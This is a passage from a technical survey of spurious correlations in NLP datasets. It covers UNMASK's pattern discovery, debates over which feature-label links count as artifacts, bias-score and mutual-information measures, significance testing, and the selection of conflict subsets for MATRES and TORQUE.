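In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to suggest patterns and then checked whether trained classifiers depended on them. For MultiNLI, they gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40 and asked for up to five patterns per batch that recurred in the examples but weren't essential to the task. They withheld the labels so that GPT-4o couldn't use them to choose patterns.

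For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of Python code that checks whether the pattern is present. The code for "negation words in the hypothesis", for example, looks for any of 21 listed words, including "not", "never" and "don't". Anyone can use the code to count how often a pattern occurs, and will get the same counts on the same data.

GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns. Removing duplicates left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each line of code with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. This left 301 patterns. Merging patterns that had similar descriptions and matched mostly the same examples left 172.

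A statistical filter reduced these to ten. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds ratio had to be at least 1.5 and statistically significant in two separate parts of the data. In the first part, the filter also corrected for the large number of tests. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the surviving patterns by a combination of odds ratio, bias score and how many of the label's examples contained the pattern.

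A high rank shows only that a pattern is linked to a label in the data. To find out whether BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MultiNLI used the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava first ran what amounts to a conflict test. In examples where a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, they checked whether the classifier chose that label more often than when the pattern was absent. Both classifiers did so for all ten patterns.

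They then edited the inputs. GPT-4o rewrote an example so that the code returned false but the correct label stayed the same. Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without being told the intended answer, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the rewrite only if the labels agreed. For each pair, they calculated

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where y is the label linked to the pattern and p is the probability the classifier gives it. They counted a pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The base rate of each label in the sample was one third.

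| Pattern | Label | Bias score, percent | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | entailment | 39 | 3.49 | yes | yes |
| more than half the words shared | entailment | 54 | 3.18 | yes | yes |
| negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 53 | 2.86 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 60 | 3.26 | yes | yes |
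| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 72 | 5.39 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 83 | 10.01 | not shown | not shown |

The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. How strongly a pattern was linked to a label in the data was a poor guide to whether the edits confirmed it. Sharing more than two words has a bias score only 6 points above the base rate, yet both classifiers used this pattern, probably because it occurs in most entailment examples. RoBERTa also passed the conflict test on four patterns that the edits didn't confirm, so a classifier can make the expected errors on conflict examples for reasons other than using the pattern.

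### Where UNMASK falls short

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither classifier uses the pattern with the highest bias score. The evidence is weak because they had only 27 edited pairs for that pattern. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation words, which had 421 pairs. They estimate that a test with 27 pairs had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed.

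The edits don't always remove the described pattern. In one example, the hypothesis was that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" because no one knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". "Cannot" and "unknown" aren't on the list of 21 words, so the code counted the negation as removed, though a reader would still see it. A human reviewer who checked 100 edited examples judged that 94 had kept their correct label and 98 had lost the pattern.

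GPT-4o also removed all the patterns it could from an example in one rewrite. The drop in probability therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the process reduced 1,695 candidates to ten patterns. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and covered six of the eight groups the dataset's annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers, though one, interjections, failed on BERT when GPT-4o removed it alone. The largest effect, a fall of about 66 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Calling this pattern spurious is odd, because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

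The result for film reviews was the opposite. All ten patterns from IMDB, a dataset of reviews labelled as positive or negative, were lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". The edits confirmed none of the eight that had enough examples to test, and the average change in probability was 0.67 points. The edits also confirmed none of the five testable patterns from SST-2, a dataset of shorter review sentences.

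Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are "what the task measures", but one could say the same of insults in a toxicity task. A simpler explanation for IMDB is that its reviews average 231 words and contain many signs of the writer's opinion, so a classifier can still recognise the opinion after an edit removes a few.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench2, a dataset of better and worse chatbot answers, without testing any model. In the safety section, refusing a request for personal information went with the better answer every time, and refusing is presumably what a safe chatbot should do. In another section, the names of Harry Potter houses went with the better answer, which they attribute to the topics that happened to be in the data. The statistics alone don't show whether a pattern is a legitimate reason for preferring an answer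 or an accident of the dataset.

### Which links are illegitimate?

Gardner and colleagues argue that for tasks that test language understanding, every link between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a text means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which tells a reader little about the meaning of the whole.
2. A single word can therefore occur in texts with any label. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review through negation, metaphor or sarcasm.
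3. If a model can predict the label from one word, it has learned something other than how words combine, such as how often reviewers use that word.
4. A dataset that tests understanding should rule this out, so for any feature x_i, each label y should be equally likely. With two labels, p(y | x_i) = 0.5.

They allow that relying on the word "amazing" is sensible if the aim is only to sort film reviews accurately. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they note exceptions. One of their tests is to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, and they don't count this pattern as an artifact.

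The weak point is the move to the fourth step. A word that doesn't settle the meaning of a text can still make one meaning more likely. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses sentences like "the pizza was amazing" to show what the condition would require. Each sentence consists of a topic, a linking verb and an adjective, and by construction its sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

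Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80 percent of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. A feature can therefore correlate with the label without affecting it.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose 100 sentences are divided evenly among four combinations:

| | good adjective ("delicious") | bad adjective ("disappointing") |
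|---|---|---|
| "was" | 25 positive | 25 negative |
| "wasn't" | 25 negative | 25 positive |

Half the sentences with "delicious" and half of those with "wasn't" are positive, so neither word predicts the label. This is the balance that Gardner and colleagues ask for. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment.

Real reviews are rarely balanced like this. If reviewers express their opinion directly nine times in ten, and positive and negative sentences are equally common, 90 percent of the sentences with a favorable adjective are positive. The imbalance arises because people don't negate adjectives very often, not because the data was collected carelessly. Eisenstein points out that each additional grammatical construction would need its own balance, so a dataset that satisfied the condition for every word would be extremely rare.

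He therefore suggests concentrating on features that predict the label but can change without affecting the label. Their link to the label is also the most likely to fail on new data. Reviewers in a new dataset might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Counts can't identify these features, so someone who knows the task has to judge whether changing a feature should change the label.

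### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) turns this judgement into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature might appear.

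An irrelevant feature scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing Spielberg with any other director would leave the review positive. Negation in NLI is necessary but not sufficient, so even a perfect reader has to take it into account. If a premise says that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow", removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't reliably produce one.

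The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, but notes that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any feature. Measuring the probabilities also takes a lot of work, because people have to judge the correct labels of the edited examples. For many features, though, someone who knows the task can tell whether each probability is high or low.

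If a pattern is irrelevant, an evaluator can replace it and expect the same answer. If it is necessary, replacing it often changes the correct answer, so the evaluator has to keep it and vary the rest of the text, which introduces new difficulties. On HANS, where the hypothesis always reuses the premise's words, RoBERTa-large got 56.2 percent of the non-entailment examples right, compared with 93.6 percent of MultiNLI's own non-entailment examples with high word overlap. The pattern is nearly the same in both sets, but HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI.

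### "Amazing" and the past tense

In Ravuru and Srivastava's IMDB sample, 83 percent of the reviews containing "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were positive. Gardner and colleagues consider such a link between words and sentiment spurious, because a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by one word. The link is not spurious by Eisenstein's criterion, because replacing "amazing" with "greasy" in a sentence about pizza changes the sentiment.

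The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency depend on review length. In a four-word review, "amazing" may be the only sign of the writer's opinion, which would make it necessary. In a 231-word review, removing it would seldom change the label, and adding it to a long complaint would seldom make the label positive. The same word can therefore be necessary in a dataset of short reviews and nearly irrelevant in a dataset of long ones.

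Tense is harder to dismiss as an artifact because English uses it to show when things happen. In the invented sentence "The company raised prices and plans layoffs", the raising comes before the planning. Changing "raised" to "will raise" reverses the order, so the link between this pair of tenses and *before* isn't spurious by Eisenstein's criterion. But the pair isn't sufficient to infer *before*, because in "He arrived an hour after the shop usually opens", the past-tense event comes after the present-tense one.

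The past tense on its own is often irrelevant. "She locked the door after he left" and "She locks the door after he leaves" describe the same order of events. In the sentence about the company, the contrast between the two tenses matters, and this contrast is already a combination of features. Gardner and colleagues' condition applies to single features, so whether it covers tense pairs depends on what counts as a simple feature. If it does cover them, a dataset would have to break the link between tense and time that people rely on when they read.

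An evaluator can score a pattern without settling this dispute, because a model that gets the shop sentence wrong has made a mistake whether or not tense is legitimate evidence. The dispute matters more for deciding what a better model should do. Such a model should ignore a director's name completely but weigh tense against words such as "after".

### The cost of leaving a pattern out

If a model relies on a pattern that the evaluator didn't score, the conflict gap may not reveal it. Suppose a model always assumes that events happened in the order the text mentions them, and that this is right for 80 percent of a test set of 1,000 examples. The evaluator has scored only verb pairs, which gives a conflict subset of 100 examples. If the order of mention is equally reliable in the conflict subset and the rest of the test set, the model scores 80 percent on both. The conflict gap is then zero,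 although the model uses only the order of mention, which also gives the right answer for the doctor sentence.

The overall score includes the 200 errors but doesn't show that they have a common cause. To find that cause, the evaluator would have to separately score the examples where the order of mention is misleading. The model would score zero on those and 100 percent on the others.

When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words in CivilComments by how strongly they were associated with a label, the top ten were all insults. An evaluator with only that list would have had no reason to look separately at harmless comments that mention Muslims or gay people, although both classifiers were more likely to call a comment toxic when it contained words for these groups. UNMASK found those patterns, but its instructions allow only basic operations on text, so it couldn't have tested for a pair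 of tenses or a grammatical link without an added parser. Partial-input models and clustering can flag examples without being given a pattern, but the evaluator then has to work out what those examples have in common.

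## Scoring patterns and selecting the conflict subset

After choosing the patterns, an evaluator has to turn counts into scores, and scores into a list of test examples. Fang and colleagues write the bias score of a pattern P for a relation r as

b(P, r) = c(P, r) / Σ_{r′ ∈ R} c(P, r′),

where c(P, r) is the number of training examples that have both the pattern and the relation, and R is the set of relations that the evaluator counts.

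The invented training set below has 1,000 pairs of events and four relations. Pattern A could be a common pair of tenses and pattern B a pair of unusual verbs.

| Training pairs (invented) | before | after | equal | vague | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pattern A | 140 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 200 |
| pattern B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| all patterns together | 520 | 350 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |

Pattern A's bias score is 0.70 for *before*, 0.25 for *after*, 0.02 for *equal* and 0.03 for *vague*. Pattern B's is 1 for *before* and 0 for the other three.

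The scores depend on which relations R contains. Fang and colleagues count only *before* and *after* in one worked example. Doing the same here would raise Pattern A's score for *before* to 140/190, or 0.74, but it would also raise the base rate of *before* from 0.52 to 0.60. The score and the base rate have to cover the same relations, or comparing them is misleading. In MATRES, the published scores for a past tense paired with a base form are 70 percent *before*, 27 percent *after* and 3 percent *equal*. These add up to 100 percent, so they apparently leave out *vague*, which is also a MATRES label.

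### Strong links and frequent ones

Pattern B has the higher score for *before*, but that score comes from three examples. Researchers have used several other measures, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to a pattern's frequency.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a pattern and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(P, r) = ln [ p(P, r) / (p(P) · p(r)) ] = ln [ b(P, r) / p(r) ],

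where p(r) is the label's base rate. It is zero if the two are unrelated and negative if they occur together less often than expected. Gururangan and colleagues used it to find the telltale words in SNLI and MultiNLI. For any one label, PMI ranks patterns in the same order as the bias score, because the base rate is the same for all of them. It is more useful for comparing labels. Pattern A's bias scores for *equal* and *vague* are almost the same, but its PMI is −0.41 for *equal* and −1.20 for *vague*, because *vague* is normally much more common.

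Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by p(P, r), the share of all examples in the dataset that have both the pattern and the label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019) used it on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. They chose LMI because the bias score favours rare phrases. Most of the top phrases for *refutes* were negations such as "did not", "yet to" and "refused to", which annotators had added when they altered claims to make them false.

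Normalised PMI instead divides PMI by −ln p(P, r), so a pattern and a label that occur only together score 1. The last row of the table gives the z-statistic, which measures how far a share is from the share expected by chance.

| Measure for *before* | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| bias score | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| PMI | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| normalised PMI | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LMI | 0.042 | 0.002 |
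| z-statistic | 5.1 | 1.7 |

Pattern B comes first on the bias score and PMI, and pattern A on the other three.

LMI can also give frequency too much weight. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked two-word phrases in SNLI by their LMI with *contradiction*. The top phrase was "in the", although only 42 percent of its occurrences carry that label, against a base rate of about a third. "Nobody is", which occurs only with *contradiction*, came sixth. Román Jaimes proposed multiplying PMI by the logarithm of the number of joint occurrences instead, which gives frequency much less weight.

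| Phrase in SNLI | occurrences | bias score for *contradiction* | LMI (in counts) | log-frequency version | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the" | 33,127 | 0.42 | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 0.86 | 3,097 | 7.75 | 68 |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1,962 | 8.26 | 60 |

The z-statistics and the 2.2 are calculated from the published counts. The log-frequency version ranks "nobody is" first, and its top 15 phrases all have bias scores of at least 0.83.

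A model may well learn something from "in the", although Román Jaimes considers the phrase uninformative. Its z-statistic of 33 rules out chance, and Gardner and colleagues found that classifiers had picked up slight skews in words as common as "for" and "to". But the phrase is a poor basis for a conflict subset, because 58 percent of the examples that contain it have a label other than the one it is associated with. A model that relied on it would be only weakly biased toward the wrong answer on those examples.

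These measures also work for patterns that aren't words. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset for checking claims against text and tables, tracked normalised PMI during annotation and found no strong link between a claim's words and its verdict. It did find a value of 0.14 between the verdict *supported* and evidence that was the first element on its page, about the same as pattern A's 0.15 for *before*.

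### Separating a skew from chance

Ravuru and Srivastava define an artifact as any feature and label for which the label's share among examples with the feature differs from its base rate. In a finite dataset the two shares almost never match exactly, so in practice the definition needs a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues use the z-statistic

z = (b − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

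where b is the bias score, n is the number of examples with the pattern and p₀ is the share expected if the pattern and the label are unrelated. The denominator is the typical sampling error of a share based on n examples. For pattern A and *before*, the calculation is

(0.70 − 0.52) / √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 5.1.

The same formula gives 1.7 for pattern B, but three examples are too few for the normal approximation that turns a z-statistic into a probability. The approximation gives an unrelated pattern about a 5 percent chance of scoring this high, but the exact chance of *before* on all three examples is 0.52³, or 14 percent.

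An evaluator who tests thousands of patterns will find many such coincidences. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01. Even if no word had any link to a given label, about 280 would be expected to pass by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word then had to reach a level of 0.01/28,000, or about one in 2.8 million, which takes a z-statistic of about 5. The share a word needs depends on how often it occurs:

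| Occurrences of the word | lowest share that passes, percent (base rate 33.3) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 34 |

A word that always has the same label must occur at least 14 times to pass, but a word that occurs 100,000 times can pass with a skew of less than one percentage point.

Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words this way than one would expect from a PMI ranking. SNLI's labels are almost balanced, so a cutoff on PMI is effectively a fixed cutoff on the bias score. With a cutoff of 60 percent, for example, an evaluator would miss a word that occurs 10,000 times and appears with one label 40 percent of the time. An evaluator who ranks by PMI also has to choose a minimum frequency, since words that occur only once would otherwise rank highest.

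The test works for pairs as well as single words. In the "ate spaghetti with forks" task, Gardner and colleagues applied it to each verb paired with its preposition. Many of the pairs were above or close to the significance line. An evaluator can test verb pairs or tense pairs in the same way.

When some labels are much more common than others, p₀ should be each label's base rate. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) built a set of 5,000 statements about everyday events, about 22 percent of them plausible. A word that occurs 100 times, 78 of them in implausible statements, matches the base rate, but testing it against an even split would give a z-statistic of 5.6. With the base rates as p₀, a minimum of 20 occurrences and a correction for 3,852 words, they flagged 83 words. The correction was stricter than necessary because it also covered words too rare to be considered.

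Dataset builders can use the test before they release a dataset. For *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) generated Japanese NLI examples about time by filling templates with words, and tested the words during construction. When a word was linked to a label, they changed the vocabulary or the templates. In the finished training set, only one word, a past-tense verb form, was still above the test's threshold, and only slightly. In an older English dataset for temporal NLI, many words were above it. This comparison favours JAMP, because with ten times as many examples the test detects skews about a third as large. JAMP has 9,750 training examples, while the English analysis used a sample of 100,000.

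### Smoothing and minimum counts

A significance test shows which patterns to distrust, but it doesn't give them a better score. Smoothing does, by adding imaginary examples to every pattern's counts before calculating the shares. Suppose each pattern gets ten extra examples, divided among the labels according to their base rates, so that *before* gets 5.2 of them. Pattern B's score for *before* becomes

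(3 + 5.2) / (3 + 10) = 0.63.

Pattern A's score drops only from 0.70 to 0.69, and A now ranks above B. The fewer examples a pattern has, the closer smoothing brings its score to the base rate.

Gururangan and colleagues smoothed much more heavily, adding 100 to each raw count to bring out the words most useful for telling the labels apart. In a dataset with three labels, this would lower the score of a word that occurs three times, always with the same label, from 1 to about 0.34. A word that occurs 1,784 times, always with the same label, would still score about 0.90.

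Adding the same number to every label works for SNLI because its labels are about equally common, but it would distort the scores in the invented data. If the ten extra examples were split evenly, with 2.5 for each relation, pattern B's score for *before* would be 5.5/13, or 0.42. That is below the base rate of 0.52, even though all of the pattern's real examples are *before*. Smoothing toward the base rates avoids this because it never moves a score across the base rate.

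The simpler option is to ignore rare patterns. The LMI analysis in *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset, includes only two-word phrases that occur more than 50 times. This works well for common phrases, but most verb pairs would fall below such a minimum.

### The selection rule

In symbols, the basic condition that Fang and colleagues set for a conflict example with pattern P and correct relation r is

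b(P, r) < p(r).

To keep only clearer conflicts, they also set a threshold T_r below the base rate and require b(P, r) < T_r.

A test example with pattern A whose correct relation is *after* is a conflict, because the pattern's score for *after* is 0.25, below the base rate of 0.35. It is also a conflict with a threshold of 0.30, but not with a threshold of 0.20. If the correct relation is *before*, the example is not a conflict, because the score of 0.70 is above the base rate of 0.52.

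The basic rule also selects pattern A with *equal*, because 0.02 is below 0.03. But this difference reflects four training examples instead of the expected six, which could easily be chance. With *vague*, there were six instead of the expected 20, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Rare patterns cause more trouble. A verb pair that occurs once in the training data has a score of 1 for the relation it had there and 0 for the others. Any test example with the same pair and a different relation is then a conflict, however low the threshold. Suppose verb pairs had no connection with the order of events. Given the base rates above, two examples with the same pair would have different relations 60 percent of the time, so the rule would select 60 percent of the test examples whose verb pair occurred once in training, even though there would be no shortcut for them to contradict. A verb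 pair that never occurs in the training data has no score, because the denominator is zero.

Smoothing reduces the problem if the rule includes a threshold. With ten extra examples added at the base rates, a verb pair whose only example isn't labeled *after* gets a score of 3.5/11, or 0.32, for *after*. That is above a threshold of 0.30, so the rule no longer selects the example. Without a threshold, smoothing toward the base rates doesn't change the selection, since every score stays on the same side of its base rate.

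A relation can score below its base rate and still be the pattern's majority relation. For example, a pattern C might have 100 training examples: 45 *before*, 40 *after*, 3 *equal* and 12 *vague*. Its score for *before*, 0.45, is below the base rate of 0.52, so the basic rule counts test examples with pattern C and *before* as conflicts. But a model that always gives a pattern's majority relation would get these examples right. A threshold of 0.30 for *before* excludes them from the conflict subset.

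### Selecting from TORQUE and MATRES

MATRES contains pairs of events from three existing document collections, each labelled *before*, *after*, *equal* or *vague*. Because every example is already a pair with a relation, Fang and colleagues could count directly. A model gets the sentences that contain the two events and the sentence before them. Fang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 pairs in the development set, the part of a dataset that researchers hold back to check a model while they work on it.

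TORQUE has around ten questions for each passage. A model has to pick the answers from the events marked in the passage, and there may be several or none. Fang and colleagues had to convert the questions into pairs of events before they could count anything. For example, the answers to a question about what happened after Bush gave four key speeches are "called", "elect" and "vote", which gives three training examples, each with "gave" *before* one of the answers.

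TORQUE also has warm-up questions about what has happened, is happening or will happen. Each involves only one event, so the pattern is a single verb or a single tense. One passage includes the phrase "will keep computer makers coming." The question is what will happen, and "coming" is one of the correct answers. This is a conflict example because verbs ending in "-ing" go with the future only 13 percent of the time in the training data.

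Fang and colleagues calculated the bias scores from the training sets and used them to select conflict examples from the development sets. For MATRES, the thresholds were 0.3 for *before* and *after* and 0.1 for *equal*. For TORQUE, they were 0.25 for verb pairs, 0.25 for tense pairs (0.2 for those with *equal*), and 0.5 for the order of mention and the grammatical link.

| Conflict examples, by pattern | TORQUE | MATRES |
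|---|---|---|
| verb pair | 88 | 148 |
| single verb (warm-up) | 66 | none |
| order of mention | 140 | 477 |
| tense pair | 243 | 210 |
| single tense (warm-up) | 71 | none |
| grammatical link | 68 | 42 |
| whole development set or sample | 1,483 | 1,000 |

The same example can be in more than one subset, so the sizes don't add up to a total number of conflict examples.

The thresholds for *equal* look too high. Fang and colleagues report that when the first event in a pair is also mentioned first, the relation is *equal* only 3 percent of the time. If the base rate of *equal* is similar, thresholds of 0.1 to 0.25 are well above it, which goes against the rule. Almost any pair labeled *equal* would then count as a conflict, whatever its pattern. There are few such pairs, so the effect on the subsets is probably small.

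The order-of-mention subset in MATRES has a more serious problem. *Before* is the correct relation for 523 of the 1,000 examples (52.3 percent), which leaves 477, exactly the size of the subset. The subset therefore seems to consist of every pair that isn't labelled *before*. This would happen if MATRES always lists the events in a pair in the order the text mentions them. The order of mention would then be the same for every example, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The published bias score for *before* fits this explanation, since at 0.50 it is close to the base rate. A model that prefers to answer *before* would do badly on this subset even if it ignored the order of mention.

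The published scores for the grammatical link are also inconsistent. In one list for MATRES, the link in the "Castro said" sentence goes with *before* 66 percent of the time, but in another list for MATRES it goes with *after* 60 percent of the time. Only the second list makes the sentence a conflict, which is probably why Fang and colleagues present it as one. Anyone reusing the subset should recalculate these scores.

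### How strict to make the threshold

Fang and colleagues raised the MATRES thresholds to the base rates, 0.523 for *before* and 0.346 for *after*, to see how much the thresholds mattered. The table also shows the 95 percent margin of error for a model that gets 60 percent of a subset right.

| Pattern in MATRES | examples, original thresholds | margin, points | examples, base rates as thresholds | margin, points |
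|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb pair | 148 | ±7.9 | 229 | ±6.3 |
| tense pair | 210 | ±6.6 | 418 | ±4.7 |
| grammatical link | 42 | ±14.8 | 69 | ±11.6 |

The order-of-mention subset stayed at 477 because it doesn't depend on the thresholds.

A lower threshold gives stronger conflicts but fewer of them. One measure of a conflict's strength is how clear the text must be for a model to overcome the pattern. With pattern A, *before* is 2.8 times as common as *after* (140/50), so a model that weighs the pattern against the text will answer *after* only if the rest of the text favours it by more than 2.8 to 1. For the "see, sick" pair, which had 18 *after* examples and two *before* examples, the text must favour *before* by more than 9 to 1. A model that uses both patterns in this way will fail more often on the "see, sick" conflicts.

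The grammatical-link subset has only 42 examples, too few to measure accuracy precisely even though the conflicts are strong. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent could easily score from 45 to 75 percent. Raising the threshold added 27 examples but narrowed the margin of error by only about 3 points.

The extra examples are also weaker conflicts. Their scores are between 0.30 and 0.346 for *after*, barely below the base rate, and between 0.30 and 0.523 for *before*. The range for *before* includes patterns like pattern C, for which *before* is the majority relation. The tense-pair subset doubled, probably because common tense pairs tend to have moderate scores. A rare verb pair is more likely to score close to 0 or 1, where the choice of threshold makes no difference. RoBERTa-large, the model Fang and colleagues retested, still did worse overall on the three enlarged subsets than on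 the remaining examples.

Reporting results for more than one threshold, as they did, is sensible. An evaluator should choose the main threshold before seeing any model's scores on the subset. Otherwise it is easy to pick the one that produces the largest gap.

### Why the counts must come from the training data

The conflict subset is meant to contain examples that go against what a model could have learned from the training data. With an ordinary random split, the test data has much the same skews as the training data, so the conflict subset is small. In FEVER, Schuster and colleagues found that 88 percent of the training claims containing "failed to" had the label *refutes*, as did 96 percent of the development claims containing it. Only about one in 25 of those development claims could therefore be a conflict.

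Although the skews are so similar, counting in the test set would let each test example contribute to its own score. A verb pair that occurs once in the test set would have a score of 1 for its correct relation, so it could never be a conflict, even if the training data contained 50 examples of the pair with the opposite relation. A sample of 1,000 pairs contains many verb pairs that occur only once, and the rule would miss all the conflicts among them. An evaluator looking for conflict examples within the training set faces the same problem, and can avoid it by leaving each example out of the count used to score it.

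The difference between training counts and test counts is clearest when the test set doesn't share the training data's skews. Schuster and colleagues built a test set for FEVER in which every claim appears twice, once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so each phrase occurs with each label exactly half the time. Bias scores computed from this test set all equal the base rate, which leaves no conflict examples. When the scores are computed from the training set instead, every supported claim containing "failed to" is a conflict.

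## Flagging conflict examples with a model instead of counts

Computing a bias score requires a pattern that someone has named and can count, and some cues are spread over too many words for this. Suppose a text contains five words, each with a bias score of 60 percent for the same one of two equally common labels. Each word alone leaves the other label at 40 percent, which is too high to flag a conflict at a threshold of 0.30. If the words occur independently of each other within each label, their odds multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which leaves the other label at only 12 percent. Scoring the words one at a time would therefore miss an example with that label, even though it is a clear conflict.

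Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in a benchmark built from the logs of ALFAgent, an AI agent that plays text games. Each of the 311 logs contains one inserted error, and the task is to find the faulty step. This should require comparing steps, for example to notice that the agent claims to have a book it never found. Yet a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately picked the faulty step in every log. Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered its accuracy only to 98.4 percent. The words it weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now", which few evaluators would think to count.

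An evaluator can instead let a model find the conflicts, using its mistakes, its progress during training or the way it groups similar examples.

### Examples a partial-input model gets wrong

The first procedure uses a partial-input model:

1. Choose a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to answer, such as the hypothesis in NLI.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training examples.
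4. Run it on the shortened test examples and flag the ones it gets wrong.
5. Give the model under test the complete examples, and compare its scores on the flagged ones and the rest.

The bias score is now the probability that the partial-input model assigns to the correct label. For event order, the partial input could be the two verbs. The model could then score pairs that never occur in the training data, such as "visit, ill", because they resemble pairs that do, such as "see, sick".

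Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets. They called the examples it got wrong "hard" and the others "easy". They tested three of the best NLI models of the time, which predate BERT.

| Accuracy, percent | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | gap | MultiNLI matched easy | MultiNLI matched hard | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
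| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |

The gaps on MultiNLI's mismatched test set were nearly the same. A model that always gave the classifier's answer would score 100 percent on the easy examples and zero on the hard ones. All three models got more than half of the hard examples right, so they must have used more than the classifier's cues.

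The hard subset also contains examples that aren't conflicts. A classifier that finds no cue has to guess, and with three labels it guesses wrong about two times in three. If it found a reliable cue in half the SNLI examples and guessed on the rest, it would get 66.7 percent right, very close to its actual score of 67.0 percent, and none of the hard examples would contain a misleading cue. SNLI does contain misleading cues, since 14 percent of hypotheses with "is sleeping" aren't contradictions, but the split doesn't show how many of the hard examples have one. An evaluator can get closer to a true conflict subset by keeping only examples where the classifier gives the correct label a probability well below that label's base rate.

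*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out that a partial-input model's success suggests that the data contains cues but doesn't show what they are.

### Cues that need both parts of the input

Examples that a partial-input model gets wrong can still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with six code words. They put one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

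| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. In the strictest version, the code words are the entire input. A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can then score 100 percent by memorising nine combinations, but with only one of the two it can do no better than guess.

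Feng and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose 4.5 points, from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. The model had got 29.9 percent of the examples wrong without the word, so they say that the word solves 15 percent of these "hard" examples. In one of them, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the added word is "camera". The model correctly answered *contradiction*, probably because SNLI has many captions of children smiling at cameras.

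Feng and colleagues treat the extra word as useless to a person, which is too strong. In their other example, the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys" and the extra word is "train", from a caption about a toy train. That word is evidence for the hypothesis, although it doesn't settle the label. Some of the 15 percent may therefore come from reading a small part of the premise correctly.

### Do full models ignore the premise?

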